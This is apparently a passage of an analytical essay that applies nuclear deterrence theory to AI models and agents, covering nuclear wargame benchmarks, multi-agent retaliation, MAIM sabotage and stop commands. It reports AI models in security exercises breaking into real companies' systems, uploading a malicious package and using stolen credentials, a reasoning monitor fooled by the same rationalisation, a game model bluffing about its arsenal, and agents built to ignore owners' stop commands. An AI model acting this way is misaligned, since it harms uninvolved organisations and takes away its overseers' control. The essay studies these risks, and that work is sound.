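*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives a calmer picture. It describes the results of a test that researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington built with Scale AI. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation in a crisis, and 25 each about building nuclear weapons, stopping others from building them, and arms control. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The questions had no right answers, so the researchers counted how often each model chose each option, shuffling the options every time.

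In a crisis, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use here, although it crossed Payne's nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline. A single question and a long game aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests the setting matters at least as much as the model.

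The models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers on average) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). The difference could be reasonable, since some states rely more on threats of early nuclear use. Adding sentences that described a threat to the nation's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most about 8 percentage points.

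The models advised against building nuclear weapons in 99 to 100 per cent of answers, whether they were advising Japan, Ukraine, South Korea or Iran. Waltz thought the answer depended on how threatened a country was, and nine governments have decided that the bomb was worth having. The models' advice hardly ever changed with the country, so it looks more like a rule they have learned than a weighing of benefits and risks. They also rarely chose the most forceful of three levels of intervention to stop other countries' programmes. DeepSeek's model chose it most often, in 9 per cent of its answers.

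The answers were not very stable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Waltz's argument allows for an attacker who is uncertain about retaliation, but a government that asked one of these models for advice might get a different recommendation if it asked again.

### When nobody can hit back

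Three other experiments from 2026 removed retaliation from the game, which makes them useful for comparison. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear state on the last move of a game against a state without nuclear weapons. Launching destroyed the opponent and won the game, and the opponent could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. The table shows how often five of the models launched when prompted in English.

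| Model | Losing badly | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus responded to the stakes, launching only when it would otherwise lose. GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when it was about to win anyway. When a model held back, it can't have been out of fear of retaliation. Claude Sonnet's explanations suggest that it held back partly for moral reasons. In the winning position, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs in which it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 in which it didn't.

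That kind of restraint depended on the language Sonnet reasoned in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs from the winning position when Touchent told it to reason in English, but in 37 per cent when he gave it the same English prompt and told it to reason in Japanese.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used an even simpler game. Each model either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. A model does best if it attacks while the other side does nothing, and worst if it is attacked while doing nothing. As in Wohlstetter's gun duel, both sides' weapons are exposed. War broke out in 65 per cent of games between two models and 81 per cent of games among three. Letting the models exchange messages reduced the two-player figure to 42.5 per cent, and telling them exactly when the game would end raised it to 100 per cent.

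Much of the increase in war with a third player may occur simply because there is one more player who could attack. If each player independently had a 41 per cent chance of attacking, war would break out in 65 per cent of two-player games and 79 per cent of three-player games, even if no player became more fearful. This estimate is rough because some models attacked far more often than others.

Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in a strategy game on a small map. A nuclear strike ended 46 of the 54 matches, and the loser launched nothing in any of those 46. Ricci attributes this apparent failure of deterrence mostly to the game's rules. A launch was secret until it landed and then ended the match, so the victim had no warning and no chance to retaliate.

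One match came close to Waltz's idea that a force need only appear able to strike. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 24 units of uranium, but it told its opponent, GLM 5.2, that it had the 25 needed for a bomb and offered a draw. GLM believed the threat and accepted.

### What a model stands to lose

Waltz argued that dictators would be cautious because they want a country left to rule. A language model playing a president has no country to lose, and a simulated nuclear war does it no harm. It may still act cautiously, because it has learned from human writing about war or because its developers trained it to avoid harm. Payne suggests that human restraint rests partly on a fear models don't have. That is possible, but his game can't test it, because it gives even a perfectly cautious player good reasons to escalate.

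In the earlier inequality, the chance of retaliation needed to deter an attack rises with what the attacker would lose by holding back. If a game treats defeat at the deadline as no better than destruction, only certain retaliation would deter a player that weighed its possible losses perfectly. GPT-5.2 reasoned similarly on the last turn of one game, writing that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Its change of behaviour under deadlines is therefore better evidence that it responds to possible losses than that it ignores them.

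Under Payne's rules, all-out war also carried little penalty. Both sides lost only if they chose it on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win outright before its victim replied. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, whoever struck first would probably survive, according to the prompt, and whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". Gemini's choice follows the logic of pre-emptive attack when weapons are vulnerable, whereas Waltz's claim is about weapons that would survive a first strike.

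Other features of these games also make their results hard to interpret. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that a language model often decides both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so the model acting as referee can cause escalation too. In Rivera and colleagues' game, GPT-3.5 wrote the daily summary of consequences. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran an AI-played wargame between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and argue that nobody yet knows what makes the models escalate. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research centre in London, argues that abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation and that a detailed scenario, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, would be more useful.

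The models may also behave differently because their prompts state or suggest that the crisis is a game. Several of Touchent's models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. They took part only after he presented the decision as a move in an academic game, so his launch rates come from prompts that made clear no one would die. Rivera and colleagues avoided saying that their game was a simulation and rarely saw nuclear use, but their models were older and their rules were different.

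All this evidence is dated, because developers have since released stronger models than the ones Payne and Jensen and colleagues tested. The few results for newer models don't show a clear trend. In November 2026, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi 2026) reported an informal test in which a leader could save 1,000 of his own civilians only by bombing a missile battery and killing 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. The number of deaths was the same in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

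A fair comparison with people would also require human players in the same games. Payne contrasts his results with the absence of nuclear use since 1945, but the leaders of those years could lose real cities. Like the models, human players in a wargame have no real cities to lose, and some of them might also fire a nuclear weapon to avoid losing on the last turn. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested human players. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which heavily computerized wargames led to nuclear use more often, but those games didn't use language models.

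The results are mainly a reason not to use these simulations to test Waltz's premise. His rule implies that attacks should become rare once the victim has even a small chance of hitting back. Testing this would require running the same crisis many times with the same model and changing only that chance, which none of these experiments did. GPT-5.2 answered very differently in Touchent's game, where retaliation was impossible, than in the benchmark, where it usually wasn't ruled out. Waltz would predict this difference, but the two tests also differed in almost every other way.

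The experiments do weaken the assumption that a model cautious in one setting will be cautious in another. A deadline, a country's name or the language a model reasons in can change what it does, even when the damage at stake stays the same. Waltz's argument requires decision-makers whose caution depends on the damage they would suffer, and rivals who can count on that caution.

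## 2025–2026: would many AI agents able to retaliate be stable or fragile?

In the simulated crises, AI models had the powers of national leaders. Most AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks on their own, have much smaller powers, and there will be many more of them than there are nuclear states. Suppose many agents work for different owners, and each can cause an attacker a moderate loss after being attacked. An attacker might steal an agent's funds or corrupt its data, and the agent might retaliate by refusing to deal with the attacker again or by claiming a penalty written into a contract. The agent's ability to retaliate is secure if the attack can't remove it.

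Waltz's and Sagan's theories are about governments, and so is most writing on AI and deterrence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this case. It surveys what can go wrong when agents with different owners meet, but it doesn't test Waltz's argument. Applying his argument to a population of agents is therefore an inference, and the figures in the examples are invented.

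### A modest penalty has to be a likely one

Waltz could rely on a tiny chance of retaliation because losing a city far outweighs anything an attacker could gain. When the penalty is moderate, deterrence requires a much higher chance of retaliation under the same inequality, *q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

| Net loss from retaliation, as a multiple of the gain | Chance of retaliation needed to deter |
|---|---|
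| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |

An attacker facing a penalty about as large as its gain is in the same position as a government before 1945. It has to estimate its chances with some care, and an error that wouldn't matter in the nuclear case can change its decision. Waltz blamed most wars on such errors.

Repeated dealings can increase the penalty for attacking. If an attack gains the attacker 5 and the victim then refuses 30 days of business worth 1 a day, the attacker's net loss is 25, and a 17 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attack. But this penalty only works if the attacker continues to exist after the attack. Hammond and colleagues point out that an owner can easily create and destroy agents, and they suggest giving each agent a unique identifier so that it can acquire a reputation.

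Hammond and colleagues describe a test called GovSim, which gives some evidence of how agents behave when they meet repeatedly. In it, 15 language models shared a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. The models date from 2024 or before, so this figure may be too pessimistic for today's. In earlier work with simpler agents, when one took too much, others often responded by taking more themselves, which ruined the resource faster.

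### Copies help unless they share a flaw

AI agents look easier to make survivable than missiles, because an owner can keep copies of an agent in many places. But as with the Soviet submarines and the Okhotsk cable, having many gives little protection if a single discovery exposes them all. For agents, that discovery could be a flaw that every copy shares.

The same problem can affect agents with different owners. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models. Agents built on the same model would share its weaknesses.

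Suppose each model has a 1 per cent chance per year of having a flaw that lets an attacker disarm every agent running on it. If a hundred agents run on a hundred unrelated models, about one agent a year loses its ability to retaliate, and losing 25 in the same year is practically impossible. If the agents are split evenly among four unrelated models, the average loss is still one a year, but each year there is about a 4 per cent chance of losing at least 25 together. An owner who looked only at its own agent would see the same 1 per cent risk in both cases.

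Whoever found such a flaw would also have a reason to use it quickly, before somebody else found it or the developer fixed it. The attacker's own agents might have the same flaw, which could make the attacker more cautious or more hurried. This is Schelling's problem of reciprocal fear, except that the vulnerability is a software flaw rather than exposed bombers.

### Knowing whom to punish

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney listed seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including a victim's ability to tell who had attacked. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they doubt that this would hold for attacks by AI. An AI system could imitate another country's methods, and an autonomous swarm might have no clear operator to punish.

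The chance that an agent retaliates against its attacker is the chance that its capacity to retaliate survives multiplied by the chance that it identifies the attacker. If these are 90 and 40 per cent, the result is 36 per cent, and deterrence requires the attacker's loss to be about 1.8 times its gain. Identifying the wrong agent is worse than identifying none, because the innocent agent sees an unprovoked attack and may retaliate in turn.

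Waltz also relied on nuclear weapons spreading slowly, so that governments would have time to learn. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast nuclear weapons, which governments developed over decades using large physical plants, with AI, which private companies are changing faster than diplomats can negotiate. Once one agent has a means of retaliation, its developer could give it to thousands of other agents in a day. Lessons could spread just as fast, since one update can correct every agent built on a model, but so could a mistake in the update.

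### A hundred agents and a one-in-a-million failure

Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and most of them go for years without a serious crisis. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs. If each pair meets ten times a day, there are 49,500 encounters daily. Suppose that in one encounter in a million, an agent mistakes something harmless for an attack and retaliates. Mistaken retaliation would then occur about every 20 days.

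| Agents | Pairs | Encounters a day | Mistaken retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 450 | once in 6 years |
| 100 | 4,950 | 49,500 | once in 20 days |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 5 million | 5 times a day |

To go a century between failures on average, the hundred agents would need a failure rate of about one in 1.8 billion.

Eighteen undeserved penalties a year might still be tolerable. Banks wrongly block honest customers' card payments far more often than that. The moderate penalty weakens deterrence, but it also makes each accident less serious than the ones Sagan worried about, which could destroy cities.

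The danger depends on *b*, the average number of further retaliations that each retaliation sets off. As in an epidemic, if *b* is below 1, one mistake leads on average to 1/(1 − *b*) retaliations in total, which is two when *b* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *b* is above 1, a single mistake can set off retaliation throughout the whole population. Hammond and colleagues warn of such cascades, in which commitments triggered by a few agents do much wider damage, but they don't estimate how likely they are. Much of the disagreement between Waltz's followers and Sagan's would be about whether *b* stays low.

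### Why the agents might be safer than governments

An optimist could start from Hammond and colleagues' point that AI systems, if robust enough, might avoid some of the errors of judgement that make human conflicts worse. They can take in a great deal of information, consider many outcomes and estimate uncertainty. Robustness matters because in the simulated crises, a deadline or a change of language altered what some models did.

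Agents may also be able to make promises that others can check. One agent could in principle read another's code, or run a copy of the other agent to see how it would react. An agent could also promise to erase a secret after using it, which no human negotiator can reliably do. If each agent could see that the others would never attack first, *b* would be low because no agent would be looking for attacks. Most of the supporting results are theoretical, and Hammond and colleagues add that an agent able to make believable promises can also make believable threats, which it could use for extortion.

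Restraint is hard to verify. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could use neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour before it happens. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about promises between states, finds some promises easier to check than others. A device that keeps a weapon inside a boundary only has to work out where the weapon is, while one that enforces a ban on first strikes has to determine whether an action counts as a first strike, and the other side will try to fool it.

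An agent also has no generals, and one that is a single program has none of the rival factions that worried Sagan and can't suffer a coup in the ordinary sense. But many agents consist of several AI systems passing instructions to one another, which brings back some of the problems of an organization. Hammond and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first, the model could correctly answer about 96 per cent of factual questions about an article from its text. By the eighth rewrite, it could answer fewer than 60 per cent. The model, GPT-3.5, is now very old, but instructions passed down a long chain could degrade in the same way.

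Agents could also be hijacked in something like a coup, which would give the hijacker control of their means of retaliation. In a simulation that Hammond and colleagues cite, one manipulated image, given to a single agent, spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents.

The optimist's best reply is that an agent that no attack can disarm gains little by responding within a millisecond, so it can check for a mistake first. Horowitz (2026) similarly argues that the more confident nuclear states are in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that could escalate a crisis at machine speed. Waltz would have agreed, but the argument assumes that fear of being disarmed is the only reason to act fast.

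### Fifteen minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times its level at the same time the day before, largely because of automated programs that bought and sold faster than any person could follow. Researchers later concluded that these programs didn't start the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. Their owners had good reason to make them fast, since a slower program would have lost money to its rivals.

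The programs were much simpler than today's agents, and they were trading rather than retaliating. But the crash had both properties Perrow associated with serious accidents. The programs affected one another in ways nobody had planned, and they left almost no slack. Hammond and colleagues add that similar programs reading the same signals may all sell at once, and that this could become much worse if a handful of models decided for a vast number of agents.

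The crash also ended quickly. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, which was enough to break the feedback, and prices soon began to recover. An optimist could argue that agents need only a similar pause, and Hammond and colleagues suggest enforced pauses for this purpose. But an exchange can impose a pause because every trade in the contract passes through it. Agents that deal with one another directly, across many companies and countries, have no common point where a pause could be imposed.

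### Models that took real systems for a simulation

In the Tampa incident of 1962, officers mistook a simulation for a real attack. In 2026, several AI models made the opposite error and mistook real systems for part of a simulation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the cases that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises and left the connection open. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organizations' systems.

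Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped once it realized its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack.

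In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a first account of three of the incidents. The company thought at the time that the models had attacked because they believed everything was simulated, but in September it withdrew that explanation as too confident. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified finishing its task and had been reckless about the harm.

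This is a problem for Waltz's argument, because a penalty deters only an attacker that takes the possibility of real loss seriously. If an agent's reasoning leads it to treat the victim as imaginary, it will probably treat the victim's retaliation as imaginary too, and a larger penalty won't deter it. The models' devotion to a narrow task also resembles the behavior Sagan expected of organizations.

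Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. As with the bomber over Thule, a supposedly independent check could fail for the same reason as the thing it was checking. Other safeguards, which block actions as they happen, would have stopped that attack. The incidents also suggest that a rule about where an agent may act should depend on a device outside the agent, since the models did not judge this reliably.

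A search of about 141,000 transcripts found such failures in six runs, or one in 23,500, covering three of the incidents. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found only the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, or one in 69 million. A hundred agents with 49,500 encounters a day would produce about two failures a day at the higher rate and one every four years or so at the lower rate. Neither rate is a fair estimate for agents in ordinary use, because the first comes from exercises in which the models had been told to attack something, and in most transcripts behind the second, the model had little opportunity to do harm.

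The incidents are evidence of individual error rather than cascades. Each run involved a single copy of a model, which didn't coordinate with others or hide what it had done, and the models ran without the usual safeguards. But unauthorized actions can occur even when a connection isn't left open by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took them in a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

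### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known attempt to apply nuclear deterrence to AI is about governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states racing to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could deter one another through a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if one state tries to use AI to dominate the rest, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and escalating to attacks on data centres if necessary. Because every state expects this, none makes the attempt.

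MAIM reverses Waltz's advice about survivability. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid protecting their AI projects too well, so that rivals can still sabotage them. They compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences so that both superpowers remained open to retaliation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a system of mutual sabotage might arise by default if sabotage is easy enough, but cites the same treaty as evidence that keeping nuclear deterrence stable took a lot of work.

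The threat in MAIM is to make the project fail, so in Waltz's terms it is closer to defence than to deterrence. The sabotage would be a preventive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept much of this. They say critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, because a state acts before its rival has the weapon and needn't reveal its role. They compare it to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. They made that comparison in September 2025, and it looked weaker after the war of 2026.

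Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised what may be the most damaging objection. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. In the inequality, the net loss from failure is then close to zero, and only near-certain sabotage deters. David Abecassis doubts that sabotage can be close to certain. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argues that it would usually delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games Abecassis had seen, both sides sabotaged each other's projects and carried on with their own.

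Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. The threat makes that state spend money on protection, slows it down and reveals its intentions, and rivals can go beyond sabotage if they have to. Escalating would bring back a real penalty, but it would also risk a larger war.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state watching chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in methods, or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance. If each side fears that the other is about to attack its project, each has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but a policy that makes sabotage a normal response also makes it easier to act on a false alarm.

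MAIM relies on a few governments watching a few enormous projects. A population of agents would be much harder to watch, and most of its members would have no project worth sabotaging. Waltz could take for granted that retaliation would have a target, since no country can hide its cities. Agents can deter one another only if they have both secure means of retaliation and something that retaliation can reach, such as funds, a reputation or a lasting identity.

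### Harm that falls on everybody

A different model suggests that some kinds of loss don't deter at all, however large they are. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, which he expects to outperform people at every mental task. The system is worth *V* and works safely with probability π. If it fails, both players suffer a catastrophe costing *D*. Deploying it costs *I*, and the winner takes everything. The leader can then expect

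π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

while the follower can expect only −(1 − π)*D*. The catastrophe costs both of them the same, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* > *I*/π, however terrible *D* is.

Suppose π is 80 per cent, *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000. A player prefers leading to following once *V* exceeds 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only if *V* exceeds 262.5. In the range between these values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both players race although each expects to lose by deploying. Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 512.5 but does not change the lower one, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

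Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a government that waits can expect to survive, so fear of retaliation restrains it. He writes that in the AI race there is "no credible threat of a second strike".

That conclusion depends heavily on his assumptions. He assumes the rival is certain to deploy if the player doesn't. If both might wait, the size of the catastrophe matters again, and Tan cites a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether winning such a race would bring complete domination. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI's power to confer dominance will stay limited as long as nuclear states keep secure second-strike forces, because the loser could still retaliate from its submarines.

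Tan's model has two players and no retaliation, so it doesn't describe a hundred agents that can all retaliate. But his cancellation effect may apply to cascades. An agent that expects others to set off a crash anyway has no reason to hold back to avoid one. Only a penalty that falls specifically on the attacker will restrain it. One of Tan's remedies, private liability for whoever deploys an unsafe system, would serve the same purpose as retaliation.

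### Retaliation that its owner can't stop

Making retaliation certain can conflict with keeping it under control. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure a nuclear launch if an attack disabled its leaders. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that such systems can strengthen deterrence because a strike on the command system won't prevent retaliation. It also gives the case for keeping a person in charge, including the example of the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. Hammond and colleagues make the more general point that some threats are believable only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to a machine.

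The dilemma also applies to agents, although this is an inference. An owner normally controls an agent through some kind of stop command, and an attacker who steals or imitates that command can switch off the agent before it retaliates. An agent whose ability to retaliate can't be removed by any attacker must therefore ignore false stop commands, and if it can't reliably tell them from real ones, it must ignore both. This is most dangerous when the agent wrongly detects an attack, because it may treat its owner's attempt to stop it as part of that attack. Saddam Hussein's 1991 orders had a similar flaw, because they treated a lost connection with Baghdad as a possible sign of nuclear war.

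The European Union's AI Act of 2024 says that people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. An agent whose retaliation nobody could interrupt would not meet that requirement. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, where people are probably most tempted to make retaliation automatic. Hammond and colleagues mention separate efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command.

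People may not press a stop button in time. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both crew members. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system. Giving each agent its own button might not stop a cascade either, because hundreds of owners might have to act together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from a 2026 workshop, concludes that current rules are inadequate for the risks that arise when agents with different owners interact.

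Keeping the stop command may weaken deterrence less than it seems. If an agent would otherwise retaliate 90 per cent of the time, and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of seizing the stop command first, the chance of retaliation falls to 81 per cent. The attacker would still be deterred if its net loss from retaliation were about a quarter of its gain from an unanswered attack. If the attacker had a 60 per cent chance of seizing the command, the chance of retaliation would fall to 36 per cent, and the loss would have to be 1.8 times the gain. By Waltz's reasoning, then, an owner would do better to guard the stop command well than to build an agent that ignores it.

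Owners could also keep the means of retaliation outside the agent. Each owner might leave a deposit with a third party and forfeit it if their agent attacked another. The penalty would still apply if the victim were switched off, and no agent would need a power that its owner couldn't stop. The third party would have to be honest and good at working out who was to blame, and if a single one served thousands of agents, its failure would affect them all.

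Waltz's states could not use this solution because they had no government above them, but most owners of commercial agents can go to court. Hostile governments still have no court they would both obey, so they would find it hardest to choose between securing their agents' ability to retaliate and keeping those agents under human control.
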